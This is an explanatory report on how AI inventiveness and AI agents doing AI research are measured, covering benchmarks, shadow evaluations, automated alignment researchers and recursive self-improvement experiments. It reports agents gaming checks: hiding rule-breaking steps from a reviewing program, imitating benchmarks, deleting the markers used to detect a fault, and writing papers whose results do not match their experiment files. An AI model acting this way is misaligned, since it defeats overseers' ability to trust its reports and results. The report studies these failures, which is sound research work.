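Inventions have no agreed unit. Counting papers can't compare OpenAI's 722 manuscripts with the single proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and ten small improvements may be worth more or less than one large idea. Even counting ideas requires deciding when two of them are the same. In the 2024 study, the researchers reduced the 4,000 ideas on each topic to about 200 by removing those above a chosen level of similarity, and a different level would have given a different number. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas may each look novel compared with the literature and still be variations on a few templates.

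Recognition can also come very late. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists took little notice until 1900, and a panel of experts in 1870 would probably have given him a low score. *HindSight* (2026) scores AI ideas by whether later publications bear them out, which is a good way to expose ideas that only sound new. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the AI judges in *HindSight* overvalued such ideas. However, checking only the next few years of publications would have missed the value of Mendel's work.

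Training data can contaminate a test of invention, because a model trained on the answer can reproduce it from memory. The safest remedy is to use questions that are newer than the model. *AInstein* (2025) did this by giving 20 experts AI solutions to problems from a conference that had not yet taken place. The alternative is to use an older model. *FlowPIE* (2026) avoided the most recent models because their training data might have included the test papers, so its results describe systems that were already out of date. Contamination may matter less for some tasks. In Zhong's study, the two models trained before 2026 matched more of that year's papers than the four whose training data might have included them.

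Finally, reports of success often leave out the failures. Suppose 2% of a system's ideas are good and each attempt is independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one good idea is about 87%. A system with only 0.2% good ideas has almost the same chance if it makes 1,000 attempts, so someone who hears only about the success can't tell the two systems apart.

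In practice the attempts aren't independent, because models repeat themselves. When Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic, about 28% were distinct. If the 100 attempts contained only 28 different ideas, the chance of getting at least one good idea would fall to 43%.

A good idea is also of no use until someone picks it out. A verifier makes this easy. Suppose there is no verifier, and an expert recognises a good idea 80% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 10% of the time. If two out of 100 ideas are good, the expert will on average accept 1.6 good ones and 9.8 bad ones, so only about one in seven of the accepted ideas is good. Selection also takes time, since reviewers in the 2024 study spent 32 minutes on each proposal, or 53 hours per 100 proposals. If an expert selects the ideas and the system gets the credit, the test partly measures the expert's ability.

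### Compared with whom?

A machine's score means little without a human score to compare it with, and the result can depend on which human is chosen. The 2024 study compared one idea from each researcher with the best of thousands from a machine. The researchers estimated that their ideas ranked, on average, at about the top 43% of those they had worked on before, so these were ordinary ideas rather than their best. If each researcher had produced fifty ideas and chosen one, the gap in novelty might or might not have closed.

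It is fairer to compare the system with a team that has the same budget, counting the team's salaries and the system's computing costs. The result then depends on prices, so a system that loses in January may win in December because computing has become cheaper, without having become any more inventive.

The hardest comparison is with a whole field. AI systems that solve open Erdős problems have outdone mathematicians in a sense, but open problems are by definition the ones people failed to solve. A system with different strengths will solve some of them easily, even if it would have failed on many problems that mathematicians have already solved. A test showing that a system is more inventive than the field would have to include both solved and open problems.

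A test of whether a system surpasses its designers should compare it with the employees of the company that built it, but those employees rarely take the same test.

### What a sound measurement would need

A test of inventive ability should use unpublished questions, so that no answer can be in the training data, and people who would pursue those questions should choose them. Researchers have begun to test AI agents on such questions. The judges should not know which work is human. Zhong's results show that hiding the names isn't enough, so all the work needs the same format and style. Some of the judges should also search for sources, for the human work as well as the AI work.

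Each side should get a budget of money and time, fixed in advance, that covers everything, including the hours an expert spends choosing among the system's outputs. The testers should also say in advance how many attempts they will allow, then report all of them, including the cost of the failures.

The ideas should also be carried out, since the scores of AI ideas changed most at that stage. This is expensive but affordable. At the rates Si's team paid, the 43 projects and their reviews cost about $120,000 excluding computing, roughly half of what Epoch AI spent on the Erdős problems.

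## Can AI agents do AI research when they are tested on it?

Researchers have built dozens of tests of how well AI agents do AI research. In most of them a program grades the result, which makes the test cheap and objective. In a few, agents carry out a whole project and a person has to read what they produce. As of 2026, agents do far better on the tests graded by a program.

### Tasks that a program can grade

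Three early benchmarks set the pattern for later ones. OpenAI's MLE-bench compared agents' scores with the human leaderboards from 75 old competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. METR's RE-Bench gave agents and human experts the same seven engineering problems from AI research and the same amount of time. In OpenAI's PaperBench, agents had to reproduce 20 conference papers from scratch, and a language model marked their attempts against detailed checklists.

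The first results, from 2024 and early 2025, were mixed. The best agent won at least a bronze medal in about 17% of the Kaggle competitions. On RE-Bench, agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. On PaperBench, the best model earned about 21% of the marks.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent cases in which agents beat human experts on tasks with a verifier. In one, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Some of the same researchers built CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from the original code and data. They now consider it saturated, meaning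 its scores no longer separate the best models.

Anthropic has repeatedly tested its models on one such task, in which a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

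This is a large gain in a skill that AI companies use every day, but it doesn't mean they can train their large models 52 times as fast. The starting program must leave a lot of room for improvement, or nobody could speed it up that much, whereas engineers have already spent years on the code that trains large models.

### The time horizon

METR uses the time horizon to compare models on tasks of very different sizes. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. To measure the horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each takes a person, and runs the model on all of them. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which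 the curve crosses 50%.

In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. When it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, it could only estimate a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

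Estimating where the curve crosses 50% requires a good number of successes and failures near that point. Suppose only four tasks in a set take people longer than 16 hours, and a model solves two of them. One more or one fewer success would change its success rate on these tasks to 75% or 25%, so a little luck could move the estimate by many hours. If the model solves nearly everything, the crossing point lies beyond the longest task and depends on the shape METR assumes for the curve. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to find out how long each one takes a skilled person.

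Some forecasters estimate the horizon indirectly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models that METR has measured, the horizon at 80% success doubled with about every five extra points. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This estimate assumes that the five-point rule holds in a range where nobody has checked it.

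### Agents that write whole papers

Timing an agent doesn't show whether it chose a worthwhile experiment. The best-known attempt to automate the whole research process is The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, described in a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. Given a broad topic, the system proposes hypotheses, writes and runs code, makes figures and drafts a paper. Its second version runs a branching search, in which it tries several variants of an experiment at once, builds on the promising ones and drops or repairs the others. It also uses a model that can read images to criticise the figures.

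Sakana's team picked three of the system's papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading AI conference. Reviewers judged them without knowing which submissions an AI had written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this was an easy test to pass. If each of the three papers had a typical 70% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would have been 1 − 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 97%. If each had a 30% chance, it would have been about 66%. A rival company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a much more selective conference, but people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

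Peer review is also noisy. When the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they found that repeating the process would have led to the rejection of about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many papers that cost little to produce and announce only the acceptances.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tests agents without using reviewers. The researchers took five papers that conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, keeping the data, the grading code and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones, using one graphics processor (GPU) for up to 24 hours. In one task, it had to find a better way to split scientific text about materials into the chunks that a language model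 reads. The researchers put the removed methods back to check that they could reproduce the published scores.

An agent running GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the method in the published paper. The researchers had divided the work into 39 sub-tasks, and on average the agent finished only 26.5% of them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

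Even an agent this unreliable could be useful on ResearchGym tasks, because a run costs only $10 to $20 in model fees and a program grades the results. A company could run the agent many times and keep the best method.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let the agents choose the problem. Their test, ResearchArena, gave 13 fields of computer science, such as computer vision and operating systems, to each of three agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers per field, for a total of 117 papers at about $1,000 in all.

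An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude's papers 5.45 out of 10 on average, against 5.42 for a typical human submission to ICLR. But it hardly distinguished good human papers from bad ones. It scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher.

Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs. Zhang's team then checked every paper by hand. The reported results didn't match the experimental files in 31% of Claude's papers, 5% of GPT-5.4's and 77% of Kimi's. GPT-5.4 mostly ran experiments too small to support a conclusion. A faster GPU didn't fix these problems. The team concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

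### Shadow evaluations

The most thorough test of open-ended research comes from Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the main question from a paper that was not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

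They ran this test with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team at AISI and elsewhere, was about the "personas" of language models, meaning stable patterns in how they behave. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be broken down into separate traits, and whether changing the model's weights can control each trait. The other, from a team at the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A hospital might use such a model on patients who differ from those in its earlier data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when these differences make the predictions less accurate, but not when they are harmless.

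Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). It had a $3,000 budget for model use, GPU time for experiments, its own computer and web access. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six, fixed a bug in the scaffold, and asked for a clearer rewrite because the first versions were very hard to read.

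The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper 1. The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success, then declared that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called "a huge leap". Kirgis's team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs and identified five recurring failures:

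1. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested their ideas on small data sets that they had made up or picked by hand, and then presented the negative results as findings.
2. They responded to criticism without creativity. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents mostly added caveats and made narrower claims.
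3. They didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, and never returned to the search in the more than 100 hours it had left.
4. They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

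The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and impressed the authors with their literature surveys. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the authors would accept a paper, so the rejections surprised them less than the engineering success did.

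Kirgis's team concedes that two papers are a tiny sample, and that the judges knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to any other. The team also acknowledges that its core members include researchers known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design and the reading of the logs. It published most of its material so that others can check it.

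The result might also depend on the scaffold. The OpenClaw bug reset the TabPFN agent 14 times and the personas agent five times, which erased some of their working memory. The researchers therefore repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This agent did find a real data set, but it spent its whole budget in a little over two days, mostly on small experiments. In a comment on the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a reader argued that skills such as budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough belong partly to the scaffold. If so, a better scaffold could remove some of these failures without a better model.

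The study also had no human comparison. The authors spent months on their own papers, and a capable researcher with six days and no background in the question might also have written something they rejected. But that researcher probably wouldn't have stopped with half the money unspent. The judges complained mainly about reasoning and choice of data, which more time wouldn't necessarily have improved.

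The AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft, but both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one, as they would need to do to help train better agents. The most lenient reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts, also barely separated accepted from rejected human papers in ResearchArena.

### Agents against human ideas

Anthropic got a much better result from Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the main shadow evaluations, on problems that do have a verifier. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents working on ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each has public benchmarks, so a program can check whether a new training method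 reduces it.

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, and wrote a short paper describing it. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started on its next idea.

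The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

If the untrained model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.9, the method closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero overall. This stops an agent from scoring well by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

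For all ten failures, the agents' top method also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A method also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose their own methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

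Chen's team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, which is normally how researchers learn that they have missed something. Each researcher made one attempt, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Taking the best of many noisy scores also overstates the winner's performance. The scoring rule probably hurt the human ideas too, since failing to improve on a single benchmark is enough to produce a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero.

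Not counting GPUs, agents are still much cheaper than researchers. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, less than one hour of a researcher's time.

Chen's team also tested whether the agents did better when people gave them a starting idea. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own. This suggests that the agents didn't need this kind of guidance, although they had already read the same literature to develop their own ideas and could abandon the human idea after a fair trial.

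People had nevertheless done much of the work that the shadow evaluations left to the agent. They chose the ten failures, selected and checked the benchmarks, and decided what would count as success. The agents also needed supervision. The team caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate a benchmark or by hiding a rule-breaking step from the reviewing program. The researchers found no significant cheating of this sort in the shadow evaluations.

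*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also reported that agents outperformed human researchers, in an earlier Anthropic experiment. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and a program could again score every attempt.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on such problems may not carry over to the rest of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many important alignment questions have no clear measure of success, and work on them is hard for people to supervise. Agents could then produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a developer would wrongly believe that the next model was safe. Hidden benchmarks made such mistakes much easier to catch on Anthropic's ten failures.

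### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Tests with fixed tasks leave out much of the messiness of real work. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI published data on how often its models completed research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long each would take a person. OpenAI also claimed in the post that it had built an "automated research intern".

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads the chart as evidence that agents are far from doing research alone. The models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that their 80% time horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes from January to July, with July no better than the average. The rule of thumb based on ECI scores would give GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

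In November, Naam repeated the exercise with newer data from OpenAI and the first such data from Google. He found horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, again at 80% success. The benchmark-based estimates were now 33 and 41 times as long.

He admits that the two kinds of figure don't measure the same thing. METR's task lengths are the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field could work up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's programmer four hours might take someone at OpenAI who knows the code 24 minutes. That would account for most of the gap in September, but would leave a gap of about three or four times in November.

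The 80% threshold also makes the result sensitive to bad requests. If 10% of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible or hopelessly vague, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's November figure for this and says his conclusions hardly changed. Researchers may also have steered some runs that would have succeeded without help. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help, so agents completed some of them alone.

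The trend in the gap may be stronger evidence than its size. A constant difference between METR's programmer and OpenAI's experts would explain a gap but not a widening one. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. However, OpenAI changed its method between the two publications. Researchers may also give harder problems to better agents, which would keep success rates low even as the agents improve.

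*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November post on the economics blog Noahpinion, collected the responses to Naam's September article. The writer Theo Jaffee agreed with Naam, noting that agents can't yet fully automate even the smaller tasks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed because he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, since both reward persistence in finding improvements that people have overlooked. Others cite METR's investigation of how much Claude has sped up work at Anthropic. None of these respondents disputes OpenAI's figures. Agents that need frequent help can still save researchers a lot of time.

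### Which parts of research agents have automated

Agents can now do most of the engineering in an AI research project, including writing and debugging code, running experiments and drafting the paper, though their writing is often poor. They can survey the literature and suggest sensible first hypotheses. When a program grades the results, they can find methods that beat the untested ideas of experienced researchers.

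The tests have not shown that agents can reliably decide what evidence would settle a question, or abandon a failed approach for a better one. It is even less clear whether they can choose good questions, because people set the question in nearly all of these tests. In The AI Scientist and ResearchArena, agents chose their own topics within a field, but those papers provide little evidence that agents choose well.

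How much this matters depends on how much AI progress requires such choices, which Kirgis's team says it does not know. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team expects agents to keep making existing systems faster and cheaper, since that work is easy to verify, but doubts that this alone would bring explosive progress.

The evidence on open-ended research is also a little old. Kirgis's team tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and planned to repeat the work with Opus 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6 Astra. According to *2027*, in the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, OpenAI classed a later model, Astra 6.2, as "High" in AI self-improvement on 17 November. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, that level means a model helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A model could give that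 much help and still need a person to notice when a project has gone wrong.

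## Do improved AI systems get better at improving AI?

Much of the work of building a better AI agent is engineering that a program can grade, which is the kind of research agents do best. Researchers have therefore used agents to improve agents, and many report scores that rise round after round. But recursive self-improvement also requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement.

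### How to test for recursion

The direct test is to give the old system and the new one the same job. Each gets a copy of the same starting system and the same budget, and has to improve that copy. Testers then score both results on tasks that neither system has seen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this a swap test. If G(A, S, B) is the average gain when system A spends budget B on improving system S, the new system passes when

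G(new, S, B) > G(old, S, B)

An agent's score can rise for several rounds without the system that improves it getting any better at making improvements. Suppose a search program takes an agent from 50 points to 60, then to 68, then to 74. The program may be no better at the end than at the start, because it keeps the best version so far and builds on it. The gains shrink from 10 points to 8 to 6, but that doesn't show that the program is getting worse, since improvements may be harder to find at 68 points than at 50. Researchers can test whether the program has changed by running its old and new versions from the same starting agent and comparing the gains.

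The swap should also keep the base model, tools and budget the same and replace only the part that holds the improver's knowledge, such as its code or memory, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts a gain as recursive if the new system makes a comparable improvement with less work.

Few researchers directly test whether improved AI systems are better at improving AI. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies of self-improving systems, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 made some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting point and budget.

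### Neural architecture search

Automated design of AI systems is older than language models. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to propose designs for others. Their system trained each proposed network to classify small photographs, then used that network's accuracy as the reward for training the first network to propose better designs. The search used 800 GPUs and tried 12,800 designs, and the best came close to the best human designs. A follow-up found a design that beat the best human ones on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, while using 28% less computation than the previous best model.

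In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared the leading methods of searching for neural network designs with a random search that used the same kind of shortcut to save computation. The random search nearly matched the leading methods on photographs and did slightly better than them on a language task. Most combinations of the building blocks worked because people had chosen the blocks well, so those people deserved much of the credit. The search also wasn't recursive, because the networks it found could classify photographs but couldn't design other networks.

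### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs with a language model and an automatic scorer, has improved the systems that train its own language model. DeepMind's 2025 paper on it reports several savings:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres.
- A faster way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication sped up that part of Gemini's training code by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
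- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google included it in the design of a coming AI chip.

These are Google's own figures, but the savings are in production systems that engineers had already worked on for years. The savings also form a loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model, so improving Gemini probably improves AlphaEvolve.

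The effect of this feedback loop is small, though. Cutting 1% from a 100-day training run saves one day, and ten such cuts in a row would still leave about 90 days. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said the feedback takes months. Nearly all of the improvement from one Gemini to the next came from other sources, so a better AlphaEvolve would mostly be the result of Google's researchers' work and the growth in the company's computing power.

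### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold, the code and prompts around its model, is much easier to change than the model itself. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues had a coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet edit its own scaffold, and tested each new version on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. They kept earlier versions, including mediocre ones, and any of these could be the starting point for a new one. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50%.

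In another version of the experiment, the original agent wrote every modification. That version reached only 39%, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. However, the two runs were soon modifying different agents, so the comparison shows that letting the improver change helped over a whole run, but not how much better the later improvers were. A single run cost about $22,000, so it would be expensive to repeat the runs to find out how much of the 11-point difference is luck.

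The AI company Weco came closer to a proper test with AIDE², which it announced in July 2026 (Noqta, *AIDE²*, 2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The lower level of AIDE² is a research agent, running on a cheap model, that improves code for tasks such as training a classifier, with a fixed budget for each task. The upper level is another agent that rewrites the research agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees.

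AIDE² ran for eight days without human help, and the upper agent made 99 proposals. Seven of them together raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent spread its effort across several strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and it read short summaries of its work instead of the whole history. The summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the later benchmarks, so it could make more attempts for the same money.

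Srikanth's team then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. One involved the physics code of a weather model, unlike anything in the eight-day run. The final agent matched or beat Weco's human-built agent on all four. But the human-built agent wrote all 99 proposals, so the run shows only that a good agent can improve another one without people.

To test for recursion, the team gave an improved agent the job of improving a research agent. The improved agent and the human-built agent started from the same research agent and made 50 proposals in each of three runs. The improved agent's runs averaged a final score of 0.780, and the human-built agent's averaged 0.782. The improved agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but three runs are too few to show that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues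 call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would have been prohibitively expensive.

### Changing the model itself

Other researchers have had AI systems change a model's weights. In *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), agents at Amazon ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, as an entry to a public contest in logic puzzles. Eight identical agents worked in each of four rounds. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, while the others tried changes to the data or the training method. The entry's score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, ranking 8th of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87.

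The gains were 0.02 in each of the first two rounds and 0.01 in each of the last two. Every round started from the same human-made setup, and only the instructions about what to try next carried over. The trained models did not do the research in later rounds, so the experiment could not have shown recursive improvement. It was also a single run, and the agents used the contest's public scores to guide their work, which makes those scores a less independent check than they appear to be.

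Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the separate researcher in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to practice problems, and a limited number of test runs. The model couldn't use ordinary training, so it had to write each change to its weights as a short program. Before the model submitted a change, the software tested it once on problems the model couldn't see.

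In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew the rest. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The original model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. The edit adjusted one setting throughout the network, and fewer answers reached the limit. The model found this useful repair itself, but the gain probably came more from stopping at the right time than from better reasoning. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

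Fan and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy rises over eight sessions and never falls. But each session started from the original weights, with the original model doing the editing, so no improved model ever edited itself. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), by contrast, the edited model keeps an edit if it helps on held-out problems, then reads its own changed weights and writes the next edit. A swap test on such a system would have the original and the edited model each edit the same weights.

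### Higher scores without better systems

A process that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep mistakes in the scoring, even if those mistakes are random. Suppose an agent writes 99 new versions of itself, all exactly as good as the original, and the test score of each is typically off by one point in either direction. The highest-scoring version will score about 2.5 points too high on average, so it will look better than the original on the same test even though it isn't.

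The system may also learn to exploit the test. Zhang and Clune's team asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in which the agent claimed to have used tools that it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers researchers used to detect the fault. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the agents raised their internal score to 0.93 in the third round by fitting one weak type of puzzle, but the contest score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The software that planned each round then revised its instructions to favour changes that helped in the contest, even if the internal score fell. The contest score reached 0.86 as the internal score dropped to 0.89.

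Hidden tests reduce both problems. In AIDE², the research agent saw one set of scores while it worked. Rewrites were kept or discarded based on a second set, hidden from the agent, and the four outside benchmarks were run at the end. The outside benchmarks were necessary because choosing the best of 99 rewrites by a hidden score still favours lucky ones. Weco also measured how often an agent's code was fast in an isolated speed test but did not deliver that gain in real training. This rate fell from 55% to 32% as the agent improved, though nobody had selected for it. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

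A hidden test can still mislead if the same kind of AI judge scores it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a study in which a model's accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same while its own judge accepted more and more of its answers.

### The cost of checking

Good tests are expensive because smaller improvements take more tasks to detect. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks and a rewrite might raise this to 52%. If the tasks are independent and each version is tested on n of them, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.5/n). A 2-point gain is twice the standard error when n is 5,000, while a 1-point gain requires 20,000.

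In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens that AI agents used to improve themselves. They tested six agents, most of which learned as they went, on 105 tasks in software projects and 89 in a command line, with two different models. Three of the agents wrote and tested new versions of themselves. All three used more tokens on improving themselves than on doing the tasks, and checking took between 74.8% and 93.6% of the tokens used for improvement. On one set of tasks, one agent used 497 million tokens to re-check its old versions and 182 million on the tasks.

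A much simpler agent matched or beat the accuracy of the three elaborate methods while using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens in total. After failures, it rewrote a short note to itself, without ever testing whether the note helped. It also scored 4.7 points higher than an agent that learned nothing, using 3.6% more tokens.

This is a warning about cost, but the experiment's design made it hard for the expensive methods to recover their cost. The agents started afresh after every 15 software tasks, whereas a company could spread the cost of one improved agent over millions of tasks. Researchers are also finding ways to improve agents with less testing. Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026) describes ELITE, a method that merges the useful parts of several rewrites by reading their code rather than running each on the test tasks. It raised an agent's score on a harder software benchmark from 60.0%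 to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it published a "self-improvement" score, or RSI Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, compared with 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). The index combines tasks such as repairing research systems, speeding up GPU code, tuning training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model. OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, their weights or the formula, so 57.9% doesn't mean the model passed 57.9% of its tests, or that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

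The index measures how well a model does the kind of work a loop would need. It doesn't measure the loop itself, because OpenAI's staff and a great deal of computing power also helped make GPT-5.6 better than GPT-5.5. In the swap test, both models would try to improve the same third model with the same budget. GPT-5.6's higher score is a reason to expect it to do better, but doesn't show whether the advantage would grow in the next generation.

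### The dispute over what the experiments mean

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". Computer systems that improve through feedback are decades old, he points out, and the hard part is doing the research that produces a more powerful successor. He thinks a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world.

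None of the experiments above tests his point about research, since people chose the tasks, the tests and the base models. The hardware requirement seems too strict. If people supply the chips and AI gets steadily better at using them, the process can still be recursive, although the chip supply may limit its speed. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

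Optimists can point out that these experiments are recent. In Fan's study, only the largest of four models could make a useful edit, so stronger models may do better. Srikanth and colleagues argue that automating the search for better agents shifts part of the bottleneck from expert engineers to computing power, which a company can buy. That shift would matter even if the improved agents were no better at improving AI.

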